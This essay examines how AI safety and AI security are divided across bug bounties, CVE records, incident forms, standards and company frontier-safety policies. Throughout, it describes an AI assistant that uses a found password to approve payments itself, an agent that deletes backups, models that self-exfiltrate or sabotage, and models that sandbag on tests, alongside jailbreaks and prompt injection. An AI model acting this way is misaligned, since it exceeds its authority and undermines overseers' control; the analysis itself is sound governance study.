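The average-case and worst-case rules can lead to different choices of design. Suppose version 1 of the office assistant leaks the customer records whenever an email contains a certain odd phrase. The phrase turns up by chance in one email in a million, and each leak costs $1 million. Version 2 never leaks, but it loses one genuine email in a thousand, and each loss costs $2,000. On ordinary mail, version 1 costs an average of $1 per email and version 2 costs $2, so version 1 is better under the average-case rule. But a single email can cost up to $1 million with version 1 and only $2,000 with version 2, so version 2 is better under the worst-case rule.

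Version 1 also costs more on average once more than two emails in a million contain the phrase, and an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every email. Qi and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker may be able to cause a failure every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times.

A defence that attackers can defeat may still be worth having. A model trained on examples of forbidden requests will refuse most of the ones that ordinary users send, which is an improvement even if a determined attacker gets past it within an hour. Security researchers tend to write off a defence once a single attack succeeds, which is right if the defence was meant to stop attackers but wrong if it only had to reduce accidents.

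Designing for the worst case can make a system less useful. Qi and colleagues cite research in which training image classifiers to resist manipulated pictures made them less accurate on ordinary ones. Ignoring all email would protect an email assistant from malicious messages but make it useless, so engineers also have to assume some limit on what an attacker can do.

Safety is only roughly a matter of averages. That description fits how developers train models to refuse requests, but many safety engineers also look for the one combination of conditions that leads to disaster, and did so long before machine learning. It is also not always clear who counts as an attacker. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a chatbot strange inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as some did with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

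The label can also affect legal liability. Qi and colleagues think an American court could hold a company liable for harm if its model had no safeguards. If the company followed good practice and users bypassed its safeguards, the court might decide that the users caused the harm. A company facing a lawsuit may therefore prefer to describe a failure as an attack, though courts have decided little about this so far.

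Leaving security out of a definition of safety can have practical effects too. American regulators already had rules for managing the risks of medical devices, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance telling manufacturers to consider cybersecurity. Congress made doing so a legal requirement in 2022.

### Security from AI

Some security engineers take a broad view of their job. In *AI Security*, Schneier (2026) divides the subject into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI. He wants researchers to know which of these they are working on, and he wants the field to cover all three.

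Schneier doesn't define the three parts. Security *of* AI presumably means protecting models from attackers, and security *with* AI means using models to defend other systems, for example by finding bugs. Security *from* AI could mean defence against criminals who use AI. It could also mean protecting people from AI systems themselves, which many alignment researchers and safety engineers see as their job. In that broader sense, a machine that escapes its operators' control is a security problem even if no human wanted it to escape.

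Schneier's short blog post is weak evidence of an attempt to take over anyone's field, and it excludes nobody. The security researcher Joseph Thacker had made a more explicit claim in 2023. His *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* uses "AI security" as the general term and places alignment under it, defined as "Prevent AI from killing us". Others treat security as the part of safety that deals with malicious people. Both arrangements are consistent, so we can't choose between them by logic alone.

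### Three cases

The tests give clear answers for some failures and confusing ones for others.

| Case | Was there an attacker? | What needs protecting from what? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent | Yes, the user, so this is security | The public from the chatbot's answer, which is safety; or the chatbot's refusals from the user, which is security |
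| Prompt injection: a stranger's email makes the office assistant send out customer records | Yes, the stranger, so this is security | The assistant and its data from the stranger, which is security, though the customers also suffer |
| No attacker: told to clear a backlog of invoices, the assistant finds a manager's password in an old email and approves the payments itself | No, so this is safety | The company from its assistant, which is safety; or the payment system from an unauthorised user, which is security |

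The prompt injection is the easiest case. An outsider used the assistant to steal data, and security engineers have dealt with data theft for decades, whatever the tool.

A jailbreak is harder to classify because the attacker is also the customer. An ordinary intruder gets something that belongs to another user or to the company, whereas a user who jailbreaks a model gets an answer in their own chat window. Any victim is elsewhere and may not be hurt until months later. The attacker test has a clear answer, but the answer to the protection test depends on whether the model's refusals count as part of the system.

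In the invoice case, the answer depends on what the analyst counts as part of the system. Someone responsible for the assistant sees a machine that harmed its surroundings, while someone responsible for the payment system sees an intruder with a stolen password. The logs would look much the same if the intruder had been a person. AI companies already use security language for such behaviour. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of "security incidents", which suggested they had trouble controlling their systems.

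The attacker test can still apply if we treat the assistant as the attacker. Like the security mindset, this helps engineers design containment, but it is less useful for finding the cause. The assistant probably used the password because of how the developer trained it, and the developer can retrain it, unlike a human attacker.

### What companies pay for

In practice, companies decide these questions through bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty gives people who find a flaw a reason to tell the company instead of selling or using it, and its rules have to state which flaws qualify.

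Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the reporting rules of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 96 had no public way to report a flaw, and only 48 had rules that mentioned AI flaws. All nine companies that took a position on unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and ten of the 14 that took a position on prompt injection accepted it. Eight of the 11 that took a position on jailbreaks excluded them, and six of the seven that took a position on hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, excluded those.

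Those figures end in August 2025. The table compares later rules from four large developers: the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in March; Google's October 2025 programme, as described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*; Microsoft's scheme for sorting reports; and the security bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026.

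| Company | Accepted | Excluded or treated separately | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompt injection by a third party that works at least half the time; harmful actions by its agents | Jailbreaks | Occasional private bounties for particular harms, such as biological risks |
| Google | Security and abuse bugs in AI products, for up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, all treated as content | Feedback forms inside the products |
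| Microsoft | Prompt injection, rated by what the attacker gains | Harmful or unfair content, which gets no severity rating | An investigation, if the company judges the report in scope |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | A separate email address, and separate bounties for some jailbreaks |

OpenAI has gone furthest in paying for reports of bad behaviour that needs no attacker. An agent that does something harmful on its own can qualify if the finder shows plausible and material harm. OpenAI calls this a safety bounty and runs it alongside its security bounty, and staff may pass reports between the two "depending on scope and ownership". The safety bounty also covers prompt injection by a third party, which Microsoft treats as a security vulnerability. Two competent companies have given the same flaw to different teams, so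 the flaw itself doesn't determine who should handle it.

Microsoft's scheme rates attacks mostly by their results rather than by how they work. A prompt injection that steals another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to click on anything and important if they do. One that only changes what the model writes gets neither rating. An older Microsoft guide used the attacker test instead, keeping only the deliberate failures from research that also covered accidental ones.

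In 2023, Google's bug bounty programme accepted prompt injections that affected a victim but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that prompt injections were out of scope too. The exclusion probably covers the injection itself but not using it to steal someone's data, since Google still pays for security bugs in the same products.

Anthropic could pay up to $35,000 through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* for a jailbreak that is out of scope under its security rules and earns nothing there. To qualify, the jailbreak must be new and universal, meaning that it works on a wide range of questions, and must extract detailed information about biological threats.

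The two channels also differ in what researchers can publish. In its security rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find and asks them to coordinate the timing. People who join the model safety programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to describe a jailbreak, even after it is fixed. There is good reason for secrecy when a jailbreak might help someone make a biological weapon. But security researchers have long used publication to put pressure on companies that are slow to fix flaws, and they lose much of that leverage when a flaw counts as a safety issue.

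### Are the exclusions justified?

Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons companies gave for refusing AI reports. Eight said the flaw had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said such flaws could not be reproduced reliably, four said the risk was low, and two said they could not patch the flaws.

Companies can fairly reject most jailbreaks for lack of impact. If someone persuades a chatbot to swear at them, nobody else is affected, and OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what it won't pay for. Google has likewise said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That reasoning fails for a nerve agent recipe, because the harm happens after the user closes the session. Google's 2023 criteria contain a better rule, which excludes harmful uses that are already possible with other tools. A company can apply that rule sensibly to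 both the swearing and the recipe.

The fact that a behaviour is expected is a weaker reason not to count it as a security flaw. Everyone who builds language models expects them to invent facts sometimes, and paying a bounty for each invented fact would be absurd. But a safety engineer would treat a predictable failure as more urgent, since there is no excuse for being surprised by it. It also matters whether the person at risk chose the behaviour. Anthropic's coding agent has a mode that lets it edit files without asking, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. That seems reasonable while only the user's own computer is at risk, but less so if the files are later used to run a hospital's booking system.

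Bad behaviour can be hard to reproduce, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's requirement that a prompt injection work at least half the time gives its staff something they can check. But it also excludes dangerous attacks, since a thief whose injection works one time in ten can send more emails. A company could instead ask people who report attacks for a success rate, such as 10 out of 100, and then run its own 100 attempts.

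The claim that a flaw can't be patched is partly true. A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug permanently by changing a few lines. To fix a jailbreak, the developer has to retrain the model or adjust a filter, and a reworded version may work the next day. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says all models are vulnerable in principle. It also shows that defences can help a great deal. By January 2026, Anthropic had a defence for which no one had found a universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. A few months later, with better methods, the UK's AI institute took six hours to find one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Stronger filters also block more harmless requests, so developers can't keep tightening them indefinitely.

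Jailbreaks are a poor fit for ordinary bounties, which work best when one report leads to one repair. A company that paid for every jailbreak could buy thousands of variations on a single weakness. It would probably learn more by grouping the reports and watching for patterns, as an airline does with reports of minor faults. There is a sound case for handling jailbreaks through a separate process, but they still need one, because a flaw that will stay open for months needs someone to track it even more than one an engineer can fix in a few days.

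Anthropic took that view in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards, published in July 2026. The lack of a near-term fix is one reason to raise a jailbreak's rating. Ratings run from 0 to 4, based on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, and how easily attackers can find it and turn it into an attack. For example, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw. The same jailbreak rates 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

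Anthropic had a strong interest in such a scale. In June 2026, after researchers reported a jailbreak, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had withdrawn it from everyone. According to CNAS, Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while officials stressed that it came from a credible partner. In *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, Ma (2026) reported that the head of a cybersecurity company rejected the word because the research had been for defence. If "jailbreak" covers everything from a swearing chatbot to a new cyberweapon, people can agree that one has happened without knowing how serious it is. The scale is meant to measure that severity, and CNAS independently proposed something similar.

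Self-interest may explain part of the wider pattern. Nine companies accepted reports of model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model by questioning it, and only one excluded them. Companies were split almost evenly on harmful output, which mostly threatens other people, whereas extraction threatens the company's own property. But extraction is also easier to define and check, and every company that mentioned access to customers' data accepted reports of that too. The number of excluded reports that led to a change in the model would be better evidence. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives a similar figure for the reports Google does receive. About one in six of more than 140 AI reports had led to a repair or other mitigation, much the same as for Google's ordinary bugs. No such figure exists for the jailbreaks that go into a feedback form.

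### Should model flaws get CVE numbers?

Once a company accepts that its product has a security flaw, other people need to know about it. They can look it up in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that started in 1999. An authorised organisation, often the maker of the product, gives the flaw a number and publishes a short description with the versions affected. A hospital can then check whether it runs any of those versions, and two security companies can use the number to be sure they mean the same flaw.

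Some AI flaws clearly count as security flaws. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a weakness in its Copilot assistant that let a stranger extract a company's data by sending an email. Piao and colleagues describe the reasoning behind such decisions. On this view, AI flaws need no special treatment, because if a command leaks private data, it hardly matters whether the attacker fooled a database or a language model.

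The dispute is over bad behaviour that doesn't leak data or break anything. Red Hat, which sells software to businesses, gives security ratings to flaws that let attackers steal users' data from a model or stop it working. It uses "AI safety" for unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's documented purpose and doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. It doesn't classify such behaviour as a security vulnerability. This keeps the vulnerability catalogue useful to people such as a hospital's security staff, who can install an update but can do little with a notice that a model sometimes gives offensive answers.

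Red Hat's rule works only if everyone agrees on what "integrity" means. Qi and colleagues count a model's refusals as part of its integrity, so a jailbreak would violate one of the three properties and could qualify for a number. Someone who limits integrity to data and code would exclude jailbreaks. The definition also affects severity scores. The usual method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives a base score of zero to a flaw that affects none of the three properties, even if the flaw makes a chatbot encourage suicide. Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS* recommends keeping CVSS for many AI security findings and scoring safety findings by their outcomes for each customer. Intigriti runs bug bounties and would gain from the extra work, but the zero score is a good argument for its proposal.

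Jailbreaks are also hard to record in CVE. A CVE record describes a flaw in particular products and versions, and people expect it to eventually name a version that fixes the flaw. One jailbreak may work on models from five companies, and it is unclear whether that counts as one flaw, five or none. It may also stop working on one of those models overnight because the developer adjusted a filter without changing the model's name. A separate catalogue could record the technique, the models people had tried it on, and how often it worked on each date. Flaws like the one in Copilot would still belong in CVE, because customers need to learn about them and already look there.

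### Incident forms

A similar argument concerns how people report harm that AI has caused. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and standards bodies are considering building on it. In 2025, contributors writing on the OECD's website, but not on its behalf, argued in *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same* that security teams might not adopt the framework because it leaves out what they need.

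They give two examples involving cameras. A face-recognition system that keeps failing to recognise certain people as human harms those people, and a general form can record how. But if burglars alter their faces so that a home security camera doesn't see them, the security team needs to know how easily others could do the same, how many already know the trick, how common the camera is, and whether other products share its parts. The framework had no place for this information. The manufacturer should warn everyone if many attackers know the trick, but if hardly any do, it may be safer to keep quiet until the cameras are fixed.

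The contributors also warn security professionals against making everyone else use their reporting forms. Someone reporting an injury caused by a robot, or a violation of human rights, may have no attack to document, and pages of questions about one would obscure the facts that matter. They compare such cases to contaminated lettuce, which can kill people even if nobody tampered with the food supply.

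The contributors suggest either adding security questions that appear only when relevant or handling security incidents through a parallel process. Extra questions seem better, because the people who fill in the form often don't know yet whether there was an attacker. On the morning of the leak, the company with the office assistant would know only that the records had got out. Its staff would have to guess between a safety form and a security form, and a wrong guess could keep the report from the people who needed it. The contributors recognise this problem and want a clear way to turn a safety report into a security report as the facts emerge.

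Even so, their own examples fall under two headings, one for accidents and one for intentional incidents caused by an attacker. The assistant that used a manager's password to approve invoices doesn't fit comfortably under either, because nobody had attacked it and it used the password on purpose, insofar as a program can have purposes.

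## How do standards bodies, funders and companies divide the work?

Committees and policy teams write the standards, grant rules and company policies that determine who has to test what. They also write incident forms, usually for other people to fill in. These documents divide the work more firmly than position papers do, because people have to act on them.

We can ask four questions about each document: who wrote it, how it defines safety and security, whether it covers a model that misbehaves with no attacker, and whose methods it requires. A good way to test the third is to check whether the document covers the assistant that found a manager's password and approved its own payments.

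The authors are a mixed group. NIST is the US government's standards agency. ISO and IEC write international standards through committees of national experts. OWASP is a nonprofit whose volunteers publish lists of common software weaknesses, and MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry group, and Ken Huang, who co-chaired two of its working groups, described its AI Safety Initiative in a 2024 post. (He called the post *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, a title that Lin and colleagues also used a year later.)

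| Document and authors | Safety and security | Misbehaviour with no attacker | Methods | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | Two separate qualities of a trustworthy system | Covered if it endangers life, health, property or the environment | Safety practice from other industries; NIST's cybersecurity framework | Division of labour |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, March 2025, with outside security researchers | Security only | Not covered | Security engineers' | Security engineers have attacks to themselves |
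| ISO/IEC TR 5469, January 2024, from the AI committee | Safety, with some attention to hostile inputs | Covered, as a fault | Safety engineers' | AI developers are subordinate to safety engineers |
| EU AI Act, 2024, Article 15 | Resistance to errors; resistance to outsiders | Covered, as an error or fault | Those in European standards | Division of labour |
| EU code of practice, July 2025, from independent experts | Limiting harm from the model; protecting the model | Covered twice | Both groups' | Division of labour with an overlap |
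| OWASP's lists for language models (November 2024) and agents (December 2025) | Security, in a wide sense | Covered | Security engineers' | None yet; security engineers are expanding |
| MITRE ATLAS, since 2021 | Security only | Only if the analyst treats the model as the attacker | Security engineers' | Security engineers have attacks to themselves |
| Cloud Security Alliance's initiative, as of 2024 | Security protects systems; safety concerns human well-being and values | Planned | Security engineers' first | None yet; an announced expansion |

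### Grants that stop at the attacker

Funders have separated safety from security most explicitly. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it ran with Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Qi and colleagues point out that the NSF excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already funding such research through Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a programme that began in 2019.

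Both agencies could do this without a theory of AI safety. The NSF already had a separate programme for security research and may have wanted to avoid funding the same work twice, while DARPA serves the military, which expects to face adversaries. In Abbott's terms, the two programmes amount to a fairly peaceful division of labour.

This division is awkward for researchers whose questions involve both safety and security. Suppose a researcher wants to send the office assistant both muddled and hostile emails, to see whether one fix works for both. The NSF's safety programme could fund the work on muddled emails, but the researcher would have to find money for the hostile ones elsewhere. Reviewers on each side would see only half of the experiment, even though its main interest is in comparing the two halves.

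A division like this can last a long time. Qi and colleagues describe how negotiators of nuclear treaties treated safety, meaning the prevention of accidents, separately from security against malicious people. The two communities ended up with different laws and different habits of sharing information. Nuclear plants have operated under this arrangement for decades, so it is workable. But the International Atomic Energy Agency has more recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together, so people in the field apparently see drawbacks too.

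### Two words at NIST

NIST's risk management framework is voluntary, and companies in many industries use it as a checklist. NIST took its definition of "safe" from an international vocabulary. A safe system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A "secure" system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. NIST pairs "secure" with "resilient", which means able to withstand unexpected events.

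NIST also directs safety and security work to different sources of expertise. Qi and colleagues note that it tells people working on AI safety to take cues from fields such as transport and healthcare, and refers people working on AI security to its cybersecurity framework.

The assistant that approved the invoices could come under either word, as it could under the protection test. The framework doesn't prevent a company from giving the case to both teams, or from letting each team assume the other is handling it. The phrase "under defined conditions" is a bigger problem. It suits a braking system, but the developer of a general-purpose agent may never have defined the conditions. Khlaaf made the same complaint.

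Qi and colleagues worry that academics may campaign for "AI safety" rules while assuming that these include protection from attackers. Legislators who are used to treating safety and security separately may then leave out that protection without meaning to.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks covers only problems that involve an attacker, and it sorts them partly by the attacker's aim. For ordinary predictive models, the attacker may want to stop the system working, corrupt its results or extract private information. Each of these aims threatens one of the three properties that security engineers have traditionally protected. For generative models, NIST adds a fourth aim, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the system.

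That addition covers jailbreaks without requiring anyone to decide whether a model's refusals are part of its "integrity". Most companies that state a position on jailbreaks exclude them from their ordinary vulnerability reports. Much of this apparent disagreement with NIST probably arises because a company that accepts a report has to assign somebody to fix the problem, while NIST only has to name and describe the attack.

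### Functional safety

ISO and IEC have a joint committee for AI, SC 42, and another for information security, SC 27. IEC's own SC 65A maintains IEC 61508, a standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. For example, a factory press may stop when a worker's hand breaks a light beam in front of it, and the worker may lose the hand if the sensor fails.

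Suppose the factory wants to replace the beam with a camera and a neural network that recognises hands. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the AI committee published in January 2024, helps engineers assess this in two steps. They first ask whether existing functional-safety methods are sufficient for the component, whether those methods need to be supplemented with other known techniques, or whether no known techniques are enough. They then ask whether the AI will make decisions within the safety function, only help people design that function, or do some other job where it cannot interfere with safety.

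A neural network that alone decides when to stop the press has the most demanding role, and existing methods will not be sufficient for it. If the factory keeps the light beam and uses the network only to adjust the press's speed, the engineers can rely on the beam, the kind of simple guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

Under this arrangement, AI developers supply a component and evidence about it, and safety engineers decide whether a machine that could seriously injure someone may depend on that component. The engineers concede that their own methods are inadequate for some components.

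A technical report only gives information, so nobody can certify a product against it. A joint group from the AI and functional-safety committees has been writing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements, so this one would give safety engineers more authority in factories and on railways. It would have very little effect on the office assistant, which has no safety function to certify.

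The information-security committee also has a strong position. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 27001, sets out how an organisation should manage information security, and companies have used it for years to reassure customers. The AI committee published a counterpart for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. A company can hold separate certificates for managing AI and managing security, each from a different audit, but neither shows that any particular model is safe.

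### European law

European legislators wrote something like the attacker test into the AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be resilient against errors, faults and inconsistencies. A separate paragraph of the article requires resilience against outsiders who try to change how a system behaves by exploiting its vulnerabilities, for instance by tampering with its training data.

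A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts a standard, the law will presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. This gives committee members power in what Abbott would call the legal arena. The committee is working slowly and missed its first deadline, in April 2025.

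They could have saved time by adopting international standards, but those standards often concern a different kind of risk. ISO and IEC's guidance on managing AI risk defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the employer had plenty of other good applicants, the hiring tool that marked down graduates of women's colleges might barely have affected its objectives, but the harm to the women would have been just as serious. The definition therefore determines whether a risk assessment counts harm to the people AI ethics researchers study.

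General-purpose models have their own rules. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to draft a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with them. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

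The experts separated safety measures, which limit the harm a model does, from security measures, which protect the model from theft and tampering. They put misaligned models in both categories. Under safety, they included these models in loss of control, which covers models that deceive people or resist correction. In the appendix on security, they classed a model that copies itself out of the company or sabotages the company's work as an insider threat, like a disloyal employee.

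The overlap seems sensible because the two teams will do different things about the same model. The safety team can test whether the model is inclined to escape, and the security team can build a barrier that does not depend on the test's result.

### Do security engineers now claim misaligned agents?

OWASP's 2025 list for language models, published in November 2024, includes "excessive agency" among its ten weaknesses. This means that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, and does damage when something goes wrong. The cause may be an attacker, but it may also be a badly worded request or a poor model. The assistant that approved the invoices fits this description. The remedies are fewer permissions and a person's approval for important actions, which a system safety engineer would also recommend.

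OWASP went further in December 2025 with a list of ten risks for AI agents. Most involve an attacker, but the last is "rogue agents", meaning agents that depart from their intended purpose. In one example, an agent told to reduce cloud storage costs learns that deleting the backups is the most effective way to do it. Amodei and colleagues gave an example of the same fault in 2016, a cleaning robot that switches off its vision to avoid seeing any mess.

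In Abbott's terms, OWASP's volunteers have adopted a diagnosis from alignment research and attached their own treatment, which is to isolate the agent, watch it and cut off its access quickly. This is expansion, but for a good practical reason, since OWASP writes for people who build and run software with models that somebody else trained. They can't retrain the model that deleted the backups, so containment is the only treatment they have. Someone at the company that trained it would want to know why it learned to do that, and the list doesn't help much with this.

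MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, is less suited to cases where an AI agent acts without an attacker. It describes how adversaries attack AI systems, step by step, from gathering information to causing damage. One entry covers finding passwords that people have left in insecure places. An analyst could use that entry to record what the invoice assistant did, but would have to treat the assistant as the attacker. The catalogue would then explain how the assistant acted much better than why.

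Huang wrote in March 2024 that the Cloud Security Alliance's initiative would concentrate on security at first but aimed to cover both security and safety in the long run. He called alignment the crux of the problem, and his definition of safety also included biased hiring, accidents with driverless cars and risks to human existence. That is close to the widest definition used in these disputes.

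His post suggests how hard the second half would be. Under security, he matches most problems with controls that engineers already know how to build, such as access restrictions, digital signatures and spare capacity. Under safety, he mostly describes concerns and says the subject lacks common definitions. The few technical approaches he offers include new designs for neural networks that other people had proposed for other reasons. An organisation would need much longer to acquire safety treatments that work than to add "safety" to an initiative's name.

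### Stolen, misused and misaligned models

Companies that build the most capable models have written their own rules for the worst risks. These rules have to cover three situations: someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs it without safeguards, a customer misuses the model, or the model does harm on its own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) governs Google DeepMind's models. The latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page is 3.1, dated 17 April. But *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported an increase in Google's security levels on 23 September, so there may be a later revision.

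Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company was still using it on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, an assessment of a new model. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no replacement.

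| Company | Theft | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Same argument as misuse | Developers should argue that neither customers nor thieves will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | A separate argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage with catastrophic effects |
| Google | One route to misuse; security measures protect the weights | Thresholds for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation; safeguards for products released outside the company | Grouped with AI that speeds up AI research; safeguards also for high-risk use inside the company |
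| OpenAI | Security controls for high capability in any of three areas | Safeguards before outside release, for biology, chemistry and cyber attacks | No area of its own; safeguards probably required for large-scale internal use of models with high cyber capability |

The entries for OpenAI rely on the reading in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which includes the "probably".

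Anthropic and Google both treat the theft of a model's weights mainly as a way to misuse the model, with good reason. The filters and refusals that stop a customer from getting help with a biological weapon are useless once a thief can run the model without them. A company that improved its filters but guarded its weights badly would waste much of that effort.

Preventing jailbreaks and preventing theft of model weights also compete for money. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. This is plausible, but the duration of each breach matters as well as the frequency. Suppose four universal jailbreaks a year each work for five days, giving 20 days of exposure.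 If there is also a 2% chance each year that a thief publishes the weights, and the stolen model stays dangerous for three years, the expected exposure from a year's risk of theft is 0.02 × 1,095 days, or about 22 days. With these invented figures, theft creates slightly more expected exposure than jailbreaks. The current policy addresses both risks in one argument, which at least requires someone to compare them.

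The last row of Anthropic's current table, on automated research, also covers insiders. Once AI could replace all the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, the policy recommends that developers guard even against malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of its important AI development work and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This puts the disloyal employee and the misaligned model in the same category, as the European code does.

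Security engineers know a lot about insiders, so comparing a model to an insider brings them into a problem that alignment researchers would otherwise have worked on alone. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic listed standard protections such as limiting staff to the permissions they need, requiring several people to authorise access to the weights, and planting fake weights to catch intruders (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these would also hinder a model. But requiring several approvals works because two employees are unlikely to be disloyal at the same time and in the same way, and two copies of one model approving each other's requests would probably share any flaw.

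Besides security, the policy expects evidence about misalignment. This includes evidence that AI systems don't tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage, which only alignment research can supply. Anthropic's plans list security, alignment and safeguards as separate areas of work, and these correspond closely to theft, misalignment and misuse. So the two groups divide the work, but alignment researchers increasingly need security engineers' help.

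### Different tests for different teams

Google checks its security with penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and requires a safety case for the safeguards on a model that has reached one of its critical thresholds. Security engineers and safety engineers have each supplied the method they trust most, and Google has not tried to make either group use the other's.

It also treats misuse and misalignment differently. When Google decides whether a model's safeguards against misuse are good enough, it may consider what other public models can do. The equivalent passage for misalignment leaves this out. The difference makes technical sense, because Google's model adds little danger if a rival's model already gives similar help with few safeguards, whereas another company's treacherous agent doesn't make Google's own agent harmless. For the protection of weights, however,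 Google allows comparisons with other companies in every category, although a safety engineer would not accept that protection was strong enough because other companies' protection was equally weak.

The line between misuse and misalignment leaves a gap in Google's safeguards for internal use. Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders. For internal use, safeguards depend on whether the model has crossed thresholds for AI research or for stealth and awareness of its situation. A model that was excellent at hacking but had not crossed these thresholds could therefore be used inside Google, and the framework would require only that its weights be protected. Google says that other rules may be stricter, so it would not necessarily run such a model carelessly.

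OpenAI's framework seems better here because it apparently links hacking ability to internal safeguards against misalignment. The framework did not prevent the July 2026 break-in. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models involved were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their hacking abilities.

AI Lab Watch noticed another gap in the older framework. It set high and critical thresholds, but OpenAI had not worked out what to do about a model that reached the critical one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to do so, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company then had to specify safeguards for a model it had already built. It dealt with abuse by customers under one heading and with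 alignment and monitoring under another. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, so whoever argued for it had secured a considerable share of the budget.

Anthropic's table has no threshold for hacking, although both of its rivals have one. The company works on the problem and has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards, but it has kept that work outside its policy for catastrophic risks. The difference between the three frameworks probably reflects a disagreement about which document should cover AI hacking, rather than about whether it is dangerous.

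The categories blur further in practice. The misuse chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on biological and other weapons, which includes a check for whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. Alignment researchers have long worried about this behaviour, but people measuring misuse need to know about it too. OpenAI filed a post on detecting misalignment under "Security" on its website and one on a system for stopping AI workloads under "Safety", though web editors may not have thought hard about either label.

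None of the three groups of specialists makes the final decision. At Anthropic, subject experts draft a report on the risks, then the chief executive and a senior officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment and the company's plans are adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust must also approve it. Abbott describes a similar arrangement, in which experts keep only the right to advise.

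### From company policy to law

These policies began as voluntary rules, but legislators have borrowed from them, giving some legal force to a division of labour that began inside companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act.

The European code probably influenced Google in turn. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the European experts had made it one of their four risks. The title of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also resembles the name of the "Safety and Security Model Report" that the code requires.

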